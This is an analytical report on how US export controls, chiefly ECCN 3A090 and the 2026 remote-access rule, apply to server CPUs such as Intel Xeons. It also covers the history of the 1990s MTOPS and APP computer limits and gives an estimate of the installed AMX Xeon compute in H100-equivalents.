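An exporter usually starts with the manufacturer's own classification. Intel lists one in each processor's specifications, along with the reference number of any BIS ruling. It also adds its own suffixes, with "c" marking encryption products approved for the mass market and "N3" marking general-purpose commercial components.

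Intel has listed Xeons under 5A992, the mass-market encryption entry, since before 3A090 existed, so the entry alone doesn't show whether Intel thinks a Xeon reaches the AI thresholds. For a Xeon above those thresholds, a listing under paragraph 5A992.c would mean that Intel is treating the chip as an ordinary mass-market product, while 5A992.z would mean that Intel accepts that it reaches them. Neither listing binds BIS. Intel calls its classifications recommendations and gives no warranty for them, so an exporter who relies on a wrong one could still break the law.

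AMD has less at stake, because the EPYC 9965 is below every threshold in 3A090 whatever heading AMD chooses.

### CSET's count of controlled CPUs

CSET's analysis appears to date from 2024. It discusses Intel's fifth Xeon generation as a recent product and does not mention Xeon 6. CSET looked at more than 900 products that speed up AI work, including CPUs, and prioritised checking those with a TPP of at least 1,600. It compared each product's total performance and performance density with the thresholds, then checked whether the maker had designed or marketed the product for data centres.

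Seventeen of the processors CSET labelled as CPUs appeared to need permission for export to China. Tesla's D1 and three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy possibly needed a full licence. The other 13 were Xeons that seemed to qualify for the lighter notification procedure. CSET presents these as its own assessments and tells companies to get legal advice before relying on them.

The four processors in the stricter group provide little evidence about ordinary servers. Tachyum published Prodigy's specifications years before it had chips to sell, and Tesla designed the D1 for its own AI training computer. The Xeons were the only CPUs in the group that companies were buying in large numbers. CSET's method, which uses the all-core turbo frequency, would now put Intel's 6980P in the stricter group.

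### What the two tiers require

The notification procedure is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The exporter needs a written purchase order and must send BIS the chip's TPP, its performance density and a document showing what the chip was designed for and how the company markets it. BIS and other agencies then have 25 calendar days to review the sale, after which the exporter receives either a confirmation number or notice that it must apply for a licence. NAC does not override the separate restrictions on military users.

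In its April 2024 corrections, the Bureau of Industry and Security split the procedure in two. NAC now covers exports to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered in those countries. A second exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers certain other destinations and transfers within a country, and requires no notification.

One notification can cover several shipments, but only of the same product to the same end user, up to the stated quantity and value. This suits accelerators, which a few large companies buy in bulk. It is more of a burden for sellers of server CPUs, because a distributor that sells Xeons to hundreds of Chinese companies would need hundreds of notifications.

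Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised both exceptions. BIS never enforced that rule and has now rescinded most of it. NAC dates from 2023 and doesn't depend on the Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster do not list a repeal of NAC among the main changes of November 2026. NAC therefore appears to survive, although the rescission may have changed its details.

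A full licence is harder to get, although the 6980P is within the limits for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves, and the buyer must screen remote users. The exporter must also certify that American customers have enough supply, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

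### Hard cases

Tesla's D1 could loosely be called a CPU because it has 354 cores that each run their own program. But most of its performance comes from matrix units, and Tesla designed it to train the software that drives its cars. At Tesla's figure of 362 trillion 16-bit operations per second, its TPP is about 5,800. The D1 would be in the upper tier even if 3A090 did not cover CPUs, because the examples in 3A090 also include application-specific chips.

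The Xeon Max 9480, by contrast, is clearly a CPU, but it has the high-bandwidth memory of an AI accelerator. It scores just below 2,400 at its all-core turbo, so the rule would cover it only if its performance density were high enough. Its four compute dies cover roughly twice the largest area at which it would reach that density, so it falls outside 3A090.

Memory in the CPU's package doesn't change this. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory separately under paragraph c of 3A090, but that paragraph doesn't cover memory that shares a package with a processor if the package's main function is processing.

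Packages that combine a CPU and a GPU are fairly easy to classify because BIS adds up the scores of all the processing units on a chip. AMD's MI300A has 24 ordinary CPU cores and a large GPU in one package. AMD advertises 1,961 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of about 15,700. The CPU cores would add around 1 percent. The GPU puts the MI300A in the upper tier, and calling the product a CPU wouldn't change that.

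Nvidia's GH200 module contains a Grace CPU and a Hopper GPU in separate packages. The GPU exceeds the thresholds by itself, so a computer with the module contains a controlled chip even if Grace is not controlled.

The sum would matter more for a server CPU with a small built-in accelerator. If the cores scored 2,000 and the accelerator 500, neither would reach 2,400 alone, but the package would score 2,500. It would then fall in the lower tier if its logic covered no more than about 1,560 square millimetres.

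### The bandwidth criteria of April 2025

In April 2025 the US government began to restrict some chips that 3A090 did not cover, based on how fast they move data. The best-known example is the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the lower tier, but its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second.

Intel told Chinese customers that month that it would need a licence for chips that met any of three criteria:

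- total memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more;
- input and output bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more;
- 1,700 gigabytes per second or more for the two combined.

BIS can impose such requirements by notifying individual companies. The criteria then apply only to those companies and are not added to 3A090. Intel's warning concerned its AI processors, and it is unclear whether the government also meant to include Xeons.

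Based on its specifications, the Xeon Max would need a licence. Its high-bandwidth memory has a theoretical peak above 1,400 gigabytes per second, and its ordinary memory adds about 300 more. Like the H20, it scores just under 2,400 on TPP but is covered by the bandwidth test.

The status of the 6980P, Intel's fastest server CPU, would again depend on how an official added up its specifications. Its memory bandwidth of about 845 gigabytes per second is well below the memory criterion. Its connections to other devices and other CPUs can carry very roughly 800 gigabytes per second in each direction. If only one direction counts, memory and connections together come to about 1,650, slightly below the combined threshold. If both count, as they did in the interconnect test BIS used in 2022, the connections alone exceed the 1,100 threshold.

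### Remote access and the 12 million threshold

Classification used to matter mainly when someone shipped a chip. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips it could not import by renting them in another country.

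The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts this by controlling the hardware behind the service. Customers count towards its threshold of 12 million TPP if they or their ultimate parent companies are headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster explain that the total also includes linked data centres, which share work and data over a network as one system. Splitting the chips between two buildings is therefore not enough to stay below the threshold. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

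An operator may also need a licence after its chips are installed, for example if it starts with European customers and later begins to serve Chinese ones on this scale. Operators whose data centres already exceeded the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

The rule covers the logic chips in 3A090, the computers in 4A090 and the related .z items, including 5A992.z. It therefore applies to a CPU-only data centre only if the CPUs or servers fall under one of these entries. The table shows how many processors it takes to pass 12 million.

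| Processor | TPP per chip | Chips needed | Covered item? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 | Yes |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, all-core turbo | 6,711 | 1,789 | If the controls cover CPUs |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, base clock | 4,194 | 2,862 | If the controls cover CPUs |
| Intel Xeon 8480+, all-core turbo | 2,753 | 4,359 | If the controls cover CPUs |
| Intel Xeon 8480+, base clock | 1,835 | No number is enough | No |
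| AMD EPYC 9965, all-core turbo | 1,317 | No number is enough | No |

About 900 to 1,400 dual-processor servers with the 6980P would reach the threshold. This is a modest installation for a large cloud company. At Intel's rated power of 500 watts per chip, the CPUs would draw 0.9 to 1.4 megawatts.

Ten thousand EPYC 9965s have a combined score of about 13 million, more than the 758 H100s. But the EPYC falls below the thresholds and is not a covered item, so an operator could rent all 10,000 to a Chinese company without a licence under this rule. An operator with 1,789 Xeons might need a licence to do the same, even though their combined score is lower.

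The threshold applies to the computing power that these customers can use, not to the size of the data centre. A cloud provider with 10,000 6980Ps could rent 1,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay below the threshold. But the provider would have to know who its customers' parent companies are and keep the Chinese companies' combined use below the threshold, which is harder when thousands of customers rent small virtual machines.

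The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks. Bureau of Industry and Security officials justify the rest of the control by citing the training and running of advanced AI models, but the licence requirement depends on the hardware and where the customer is headquartered. If the 6980P is a covered item, the rule would treat a Chinese bank that rents 1,800 of them in Europe for its accounts the same as a Chinese AI company that rents them to run a chatbot.

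The same rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. If CPUs were covered, these requirements would also apply to ordinary servers with a 6980P, unless another exception applied.

Whether CPUs count as covered items can matter even in a data centre full of GPUs. Suppose an operator provides 750 H100s to Chinese customers, which total about 11.87 million TPP. At eight GPUs per server, it needs 94 servers. Nvidia's own servers of this type have two 56-core Xeons each, so there would be 188 CPUs. If each scores as much as an 8480+ at its all-core turbo and counts as a covered item, the CPUs add about 520,000 TPP and take the operator over 12 million. If they are rated at the base clock, they fall below the 3A090 thresholds and don't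 count, so the operator stays under 12 million.

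## Earlier export controls on general-purpose processors

Throughout the 1990s the United States limited exports of ordinary computers by their speed, mainly because it worried that other countries would use fast machines to design nuclear weapons, break codes or manage battles. As mass-produced processors caught up, the government raised the limits repeatedly, and in 2003 it dropped most licence requirements for general-purpose microprocessors. Large Xeons now raise some of the problems it faced in those years under 3A090.

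### Composite Theoretical Performance

In 1991, the Commerce Department began rating computers by their Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), according to *Export Controls* (2000), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, CTP was a peak figure that exporters calculated from a machine's design rather than measured.

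CTP also took account of the length of the numbers. An operation on numbers of WL bits had the weight

L = 1/3 + WL/96.

Under CTP, a 64-bit operation therefore counted as 1, a 32-bit operation as two thirds and an 8-bit operation as about 0.42. A unit that could process eight 8-bit numbers in the time of one 64-bit number scored 3.3 times as high on 8-bit operations. TPP gives short numbers less weight, counting an 8-bit operation as an eighth of a 64-bit one.

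In the late 1990s, chipmakers added units of this kind to cheap processors to speed up video and sound. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that counting the short operations these units perform overstated a computer's value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

### How often the limits changed

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan were in Tier 1, and exports to them needed no licences. Tier 3 had about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and most of the arguments were about sales to them. Exports to Tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq, were practically forbidden.

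The table shows the speed above which a civilian buyer in Tier 3 needed a licence. The first two rows predate the tiers. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2003), a report for Congress. Dates from 1999 on are announcement dates.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
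| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last five increases came within two and a half years. Between January 1996 and March 2002, when the final increase took effect, the limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months.

The government largely based these numbers on the computer industry's product plans. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, but manufacturers expected to sell eight-processor computers that scored 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. The government set the limit slightly higher, at 28,000. The 190,000 figure was the score of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

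Ordinary desktop PCs soon exceeded the limits set for high-performance computers. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2001 at 2,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, at least ten times the 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer. Until early 2000, the limit for military buyers in Tier 3 was 2,000 MTOPS, so a PC of this speed would have needed a licence for sale to the Chinese army. Their report also repeats a popular anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer with 958 MTOPS, less than half the speed of a slow desktop from 2001.

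Processors sold separately had their own limits, which rose just as fast. The Commerce Department (2000) raised the limit from 3,500 to 4,500 MTOPS that June and said it might raise it again soon. By March 2002 the limit was 6,500, and the Bureau of Export Administration (2002), as BIS was then called, raised it to 12,000 for civilian buyers.

Ten months later the agency abandoned this approach. In its *Revision of Export Controls for General Purpose Microprocessors* (2003), it explained that companies made these chips in very large volumes and sold them through many channels, and that it had to change the limits constantly to avoid wasting staff time on mass-market goods. Sales to countries that the US designated as supporters of terrorism still required a licence, as did sales for military purposes in countries such as China and Russia.

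### Controllability

The dispute over the right limit was partly about which computers a government could control at all. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991) had already warned that trying to restrict uncontrollable products hurts American companies and weakens the credibility of the whole export control system.

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments, turned this concern into a way of choosing a limit. The study treats computers as hard to control when they are small, cheap, sold in large numbers through many channels, and easy to join in a cluster. Small machines are easy to carry across a border. Low prices and high volumes bring in resellers whom the manufacturer barely knows. And if a buyer can link ten computers that are each below the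 limit, a ban on one large computer achieves little.

The supercomputers of the 1980s filled rooms, cost millions of dollars and depended on the manufacturer's engineers. Even in 2000, industry experts told GAO that the market for specialised supercomputers with very high memory bandwidth was only about 300 machines a year, few enough for officials to follow each sale.

A sensible limit has to be higher than the speed of computers that nobody can control and lower than the speed that important military work requires. No such limit exists once commodity machines are fast enough for that work. In 1995 the Stanford group estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and that 7,000 MTOPS would be available worldwide by 1997. Many American military programs ran at about 7,000 MTOPS or more, so the range of sensible limits was narrow. The government chose 7,000 MTOPS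 as the civilian limit for Tier 3.

In two cases from the period, weak control over sales let American computers reach foreign weapons laboratories. In 1997 a distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese army weapons research institute in Changsha. The machine went back to the United States that November. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for the laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and moving them to a commercial centre took two years of negotiations. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, although some of the machines were by then too slow to need a licence.

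### The criticism from GAO and CSIS

In 2000, a GAO review concluded that the controls could not achieve their purpose. Technicians had used uncontrolled parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the 28,000 MTOPS limit that the president had just announced. GAO included photographs of two clusters, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

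Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that a commercial cluster performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Clusters also took a lot of manual work to operate, and some programs could not be split among many machines. But linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost, and the software was freely available. The Livermore analysts thought ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

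GAO also criticised the MTOPS score, which depended mostly on the processor's clock speed and left out how long the processor waited for memory and how fast it exchanged data with other parts of the system. A group of government, industry and academic experts had found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS rating by a factor of two. Multiplying one machine's score by the number of machines in a cluster also gave a misleading total, because the machines spent some of their time distributing work and exchanging results.

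The justifications for each new limit were also weak. By law, the president had to report to Congress all militarily significant uses of computers up to the proposed speed. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments listed 172 such uses up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's August 2000 report covered 22. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again criticized the analysis behind the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

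In 2001, a 28-member commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, went further. It wanted to end all export controls on computer hardware and protect military software instead. It argued that computers no longer came mainly as single machines, so neither MTOPS nor any other number could adequately measure what a buyer could do with them. Protecting software seems a weak general alternative, however. Most of the officials and industry representatives GAO interviewed thought that the government already protected the programs it could and that commercial software could not be controlled.

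### The case for keeping the limits

The Commerce and Defense departments broadly agreed with GAO about clusters and MTOPS. They rejected its proposal for a panel of experts, saying they were already studying the problem, but provided no evidence of this work when GAO asked for it.

The government argued that the changing limits still kept the most capable machines under supervision. The Bureau of Export Administration added that regular revisions let American companies compete. The president's reports said that military projects need more than hardware and that most of the countries concerned lacked the expertise to use fast computers for weapons. Other supporters thought an imperfect measure was better than none.

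Republican senators Fred Thompson and John Warner made a related argument against the CSIS proposal. According to Washington Technology's *Study: Discard Export Controls On Computer Hardware*, they accepted that the US had to "run faster" but feared that ending hardware controls would give its rivals "the means to catch up".

The limits plausibly delayed access to the fastest machines, which a country could not simply replace with a room full of PCs. But GAO found that the administration had never assessed which countries could use the computers for which military purposes, so there was no good way to judge how much the delay mattered. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he favoured ending the controls and was keeping them because the law required it. By then they affected few sales. In fiscal year 2001, the bureau approved 32 licences for computers, worth 96.9 million dollars in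 total.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The change came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states at the time that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The exporter takes each processor's peak speed R on numbers of at least 64 bits, multiplies it by a weight W, and adds up the results for the whole computer:

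APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ.

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. A vector processor here is the type found in traditional supercomputers, with registers that each hold at least 64 numbers. A Xeon has vector units, but its AVX-512 registers hold only eight 64-bit numbers each, so it gets the lower weight.

BIS chose these weights because it wanted to control specialised machines but not commodity ones. The 0.3 weight for commodity machines roughly matched how much less of their peak speed they delivered on typical programs. The initial limit was 0.75 WT, which a traditional vector supercomputer reached at 0.83 teraflops and a cluster of ordinary processors at 2.5. BIS chose this level partly because Chinese clusters of commodity computers were already among the 500 fastest systems in the world.

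Under APP, operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits no longer counted. That made sense for simulating explosions or aircraft, which needs 64-bit precision, but AI models mostly use 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. AMX can't multiply 64-bit numbers, so it adds nothing to a Xeon's APP. At their base clocks, Intel's 6980P scores about 2.5 weighted teraflops (WT) and AMD's EPYC 9965 about 4.1, although the Intel chip has the higher TPP score.

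### What remains in force

Entry 4A003 in the US control list still limits whole computers by APP. *Category 4*, the list's computer chapter, set the threshold at 6,500 MTOPS in 2001 and at 0.75 WT in its 2008 version. A single 6980P would have more than three times the 2008 figure. Wassenaar members have since raised the threshold repeatedly, including at their 2009 and 2015 meetings, according to BIS rules reprinted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

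4A003 limits the combined performance of all the processors in a computer, while 3A090 scores each chip separately. 4A003 also covers assemblies that can combine enough processors to exceed the limit. In 2001 and 2008, a separate paragraph controlled equipment for connecting computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, so the rules partly covered clusters.

The other remaining control, section 744.17 of the export regulations, covers far more processors. BIS created it in 2003, when it removed general controls on most microprocessors. The section now applies to microprocessors that can perform at least 5 billion floating-point operations per second (5 gigaflops) and have an arithmetic unit at least 32 bits wide. One core with two 512-bit vector units at 2 GHz has a peak of 64 gigaflops on 64-bit numbers, so the section covers practically every current server CPU, with or without a matrix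 engine, and most processors in personal computers.

An exporter needs a licence for such a chip if it knows, or has reason to know, that the chip is for a military use or a military user in China, Russia or another country in BIS's Country Group D:1. Military users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies and anyone whose work is meant to support military products. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. These terms were still in the official online text, the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors*, in August 2026.

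The original section applied only to chips under one heading of the control list. As encryption became common in processors, more of them fell under the encryption headings, which put them outside the section. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of the Microprocessor Military End-Use and End-User Control* (2014) extended the section to any microprocessor that is fast enough, whatever its heading, and to transfers within a country. It also removed the licence exceptions, apart from one for government use.

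Section 744.17 regulates server CPUs. Even an EPYC, which is below every threshold in 3A090, needs a licence if it is going to the Chinese army. But the licence requirement depends on what the seller knows about the buyer. A distributor that sells the same chip to a Chinese internet company, with no sign of military involvement, does not need a licence under this section, even if the company plans to train a large AI model.

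### Which lessons apply to AI

Fixed limits cause the same problem in current technology controls. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues that static thresholds fall behind the market and force repeated changes. Xeon scores have risen quickly since BIS set the thresholds in 3A090. If those thresholds cover CPUs and BIS does not change them, ordinary servers will exceed them, as desktop PCs exceeded the limits of the 1990s.

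Controllability also remains a useful test. Xeons are hard to control because Intel sells them through distributors to a huge range of customers, and they are small enough to carry in a bag. AI accelerators are also small and are now sold in large numbers, so they are harder to track than a Cray supercomputer was. They are still easier to control than Xeons, because fewer companies sell them and a few very large customers buy most of them.

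The lesson about clusters applies less well to AI. Chips training a large model together must exchange results constantly, and slow links leave them idle. Running a language model often depends on memory bandwidth, where the H100's lead over the 6980P is even larger than in TPP. CPUs may therefore do much less useful AI work than accelerators with the same total operations per second, so GAO's objection to adding up MTOPS across a cluster applies more strongly. The exception is inference with models that fit in one server. Separate requests require little communication between machines, so scattered machines can divide them up, much as the clusters of 2000 divided up simulations.

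There is also less reason now to expect ordinary processors to overtake specialised ones. In the 1990s, PC chips improved quickly because millions of buyers paid for their development, while supercomputer makers had only a few hundred customers a year. AI accelerators now have a very large market, and their makers can afford to improve them at least as fast as Intel and AMD improve CPUs.

In 2000, the director of the Defense Department's supercomputing program described to GAO a proposal to control systems by the bandwidth between processor and main memory, perhaps together with the number of processors. The aim was to separate specialised supercomputers from commodity machines with a similar peak speed. This idea fits AI better than it fitted the computers of the time. The criteria that the US government applied to chips such as Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 also use memory bandwidth.

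## How much AI arithmetic the installed server CPUs add up to

Nobody publishes a total for the matrix engines in the world's server CPUs. Shipment figures and chip specifications suggest that Intel's Xeon CPUs with AMX, the company's matrix engine, had a combined peak of about 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of September 2026. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of a single Nvidia H100 GPU. The true figure could easily be 1.4 million or 3.5 million. The 2.4 million estimate is about 7 percent of the total for AI accelerators, a share that is falling. All these figures are theoretical peaks, and AI programs on CPUs reach only part of them.

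Earlier counts of the world's computing power are little help because they use 64-bit arithmetic. AMX can't multiply 64-bit numbers, so it would add nothing to them. For example, The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources* multiplied the 550,000 H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2023 by at least 26 trillion 64-bit operations per second each. This gave about 14 exaflops (14 × 10¹⁸ operations per second), more than double the combined speed of the 500 fastest supercomputers.

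### From a Xeon to an H100-equivalent

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has converted chips to H100-equivalents by their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. An H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second on these without sparsity. An AMX core performs 1,024 per clock cycle, so a processor with 40 cores at 2.5 GHz peaks at

40 × 2.5 billion × 1,024 ≈ 102 trillion operations per second.

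That is 0.103 H100s, so ten million such processors come to about one million H100-equivalents. The ratio is the same for 8-bit numbers, since both chips then do twice as many operations per second.

Xeons vary widely in how much AI arithmetic they can do. The 16-core Gold 6526Y equals about 0.05 H100s at its base clock, and the 128-core 6980P equals about 0.42 at its all-core turbo. A processor count is therefore of little use for estimating the total without an average core count.

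### How many Xeons with AMX Intel has shipped

Intel told investors in January 2024 that since early 2023 it had shipped more than 2.5 million fourth-generation Xeons, its first generation with AMX (Gelsinger and Zinsner, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*, 2024).

For the years since then, the best starting point is the whole market for x86 server CPUs, which Intel and AMD share. Peddie (2026), in *Third-quarter client CPU shipments declined -3.4% sequentially and -6.5% year over year*, puts that market at 8.13 million CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7.83 million in the second quarter and 6.59 million in the third quarter of 2025.

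Most of the other quarterly figures are calculated from growth rates. *Global Client CPU Shipments Were Up 2.7% In Q4 2025* (Mujtaba) reports that server CPU shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 were 6.5 percent higher than in the third, which makes 7.0 million. They were also 13.6 percent higher than a year earlier, so shipments in the fourth quarter of 2024 were about 6.2 million. *First-quarter client CPU shipments decreased 14% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2025) and *Second-quarter client CPU shipments increased 8% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2025) give the rates for the first half of 2025, along with yearly comparisons from which the first half of 2024 can be calculated. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is interpolated.

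This method gives 5.8 million for the third quarter of 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Center CPU Dominance Is Shifting To AMD And Arm*, an opinion piece, gives 5.5 million for the same quarter, so the method seems accurate to within several percent.

Intel's share of x86 server CPUs fell from about 76 percent in 2024 to about 66 percent in 2026. But many of the Intel chips counted as server CPUs belong to smaller product lines and go into networking and storage equipment. *AMD Hits Record x86 Market Share To Cut Into Intel's Chip Lead* (Lilly, 2026) reports figures from the tracking firm Mercury Research with and without these chips. In the second quarter of 2026, AMD had 34.5 percent of all x86 server CPUs, but 46.4 percent when only its EPYC processors and Intel's main server line, Xeon SP, were counted.

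If all of AMD's server CPUs are EPYCs, 34.5 of every 100 server CPUs were EPYCs at the time. EPYCs were 46.4 percent of EPYCs and Xeon SPs combined, so the two together made up 34.5 ÷ 0.464, or about 74, of every 100. About 40 were therefore Xeon SPs, which is 61 percent of Intel's 65.5. The table applies this ratio to the whole period.

| Period | x86 server CPUs (millions) | Intel (millions) | Xeon SP (millions) |
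|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 10.3 |
| 2025 | 26.5 | 19.1 | 11.7 |
| January to September 2026 | 23.4 | 15.4 | 9.4 |
| Total | 72 | 51 | 31 |

A single quarter is thin evidence for a ratio covering almost three years, but server counts offer some support. *Market Share* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research firm Gartner, puts worldwide shipments at 2.94 million servers in the second quarter of 2025. If all 6.5 million x86 server CPUs from that quarter had gone into those servers, they would have averaged 2.2 CPUs each, which is implausible because most servers have one or two. Without Intel's smaller product lines, the average drops to a plausible 1.6.

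### How many of them have AMX and are still running

Xeon SP includes processors without AMX, such as the third generation, which Intel continued to sell after 2023, and the Xeon 6 models with efficiency cores. In 2023 the new AMX generation made up about a quarter of Xeon SP shipments. The proportion must have risen a lot since then, but Intel does not publish it.

In its annual report for 2025, Intel blamed shortages late that year mainly on two manufacturing processes, Intel 7 and Intel 3. Intel makes its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons on Intel 7 and Xeon 6 on Intel 3, so by then most of the demand was probably for recent products. However, some Xeon 6 chips had efficiency cores, which lack AMX. Reasonable guesses for the AMX share are 50 percent in 2024, 75 percent in 2025 and 85 percent in 2026, or about 70 percent over the whole period.

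Few of these processors are likely to have left service. In *Data Center Business Strategy*, an Intel presentation, Kechichian (2026) estimates that about 63 million x86 servers were installed in 2025 and forecasts 76 million in 2030. At the sales rate in Gartner's figures, replacing 63 million servers would take more than five years, and the oldest AMX Xeons are less than four years old. ServeTheHome, a server hardware review site, also observes that many buyers have kept their existing CPUs longer while spending on AI. A middle estimate that 95 percent are still in use allows for failures, spare parts and chips that distributors have not sold.

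By this estimate, most servers still lack AMX. If Kechichian's 63 million servers average 1.7 processors each, they hold about 107 million CPUs, of which about one in seven had AMX at the end of 2025.

### Cores and clock speed

Intel does not publish the average core count of the Xeons it sells. Its main AMX models range from fewer than 16 cores to 128. Large cloud companies tend to buy models with more cores because they can divide each processor among many customers. Smaller companies often choose cheaper chips with fewer cores, partly because some software licences charge by the core.

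The average has been rising. Intel sold 10 percent fewer server CPUs in 2024 than in 2023, at prices 12 percent higher, according to its annual report as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Intel data center CPU sales hit the lowest point in 13 years*. Intel attributed the higher prices mainly to processors with more cores.

Martin (2026), in *Intel's CPU Market Share Falls To 31-Year Low*, reports that Intel's data-centre revenue rose 59 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026. Its server CPU shipments rose only about 9 percent over the same period. Larger processors explain some of the difference, but server CPUs were also scarce in 2026, so Intel could charge more for the same chip. Forty cores per processor is a plausible middle value, with 28 as the low value and 52 as the high one.

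Clock speeds are easier to bound. The big Xeons have base clocks of about 2 GHz and all-core turbos of about 3 GHz. Smaller models often have faster base clocks, but heavy AMX work slows every model. The middle value is 2.5 GHz.

### The estimate

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel server CPUs shipped, January 2024 to September 2026 | 51 million | 51 million | 51 million | Peddie, Mujtaba, Mercury Research |
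| Of these, Xeon SP | 50% | 61% | 65% | Mercury Research, one quarter |
| Of these, with AMX | 50% | 70% | 85% | Assumption |
| AMX Xeons shipped in 2023 | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | Gelsinger and Zinsner |
| Still in use | 85% | 95% | 100% | Assumption from server lifetimes |
| **AMX Xeons in use** | **13 million** | **23 million** | **31 million** | |
| Average cores | 28 | 40 | 52 | Assumption |
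| Average clock | 2.0 GHz | 2.5 GHz | 3.0 GHz | Intel specifications |
| **Peak 16-bit FLOP per second** | **0.75 × 10²¹** | **2.4 × 10²¹** | **4.9 × 10²¹** | |
| **H100-equivalents** | **0.8 million** | **2.4 million** | **5.0 million** | |

The high value for Xeon SP allows for networking processors outside the main line that also have AMX. FLOP stands for floating-point operations.

The outer columns are extreme because they assume every input is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them in proportion gives a range of about 1.4 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

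| Input changed | Result at its low value (millions of H100-equivalents) | Result at its high value (millions of H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Average cores | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Share of Xeon SP with AMX | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Average clock | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Share of Intel's server CPUs that are Xeon SP | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Share still in use | 2.1 | 2.5 |

The average core count matters most to the estimate, followed by the share of processors with AMX. Intel knows both and could settle them by disclosing how many AMX cores it has sold. Better market research would help less, because Mercury Research and Jon Peddie Research already agree closely on overall shares. For the third quarter of 2026, Mercury puts AMD's share at 35.5 percent (Lilly, 2026, *AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market*) and Peddie puts it at 34.1 percent, a difference of little more than 100,000 processors.

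### Comparison with AI accelerators

The latest published estimate of the stock of AI accelerators dates from January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI estimated that chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch infers sales from financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies rarely publish exact numbers. It can sometimes check the result, as when it compared its model of Nvidia's sales with the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell GPUs by October 2025.

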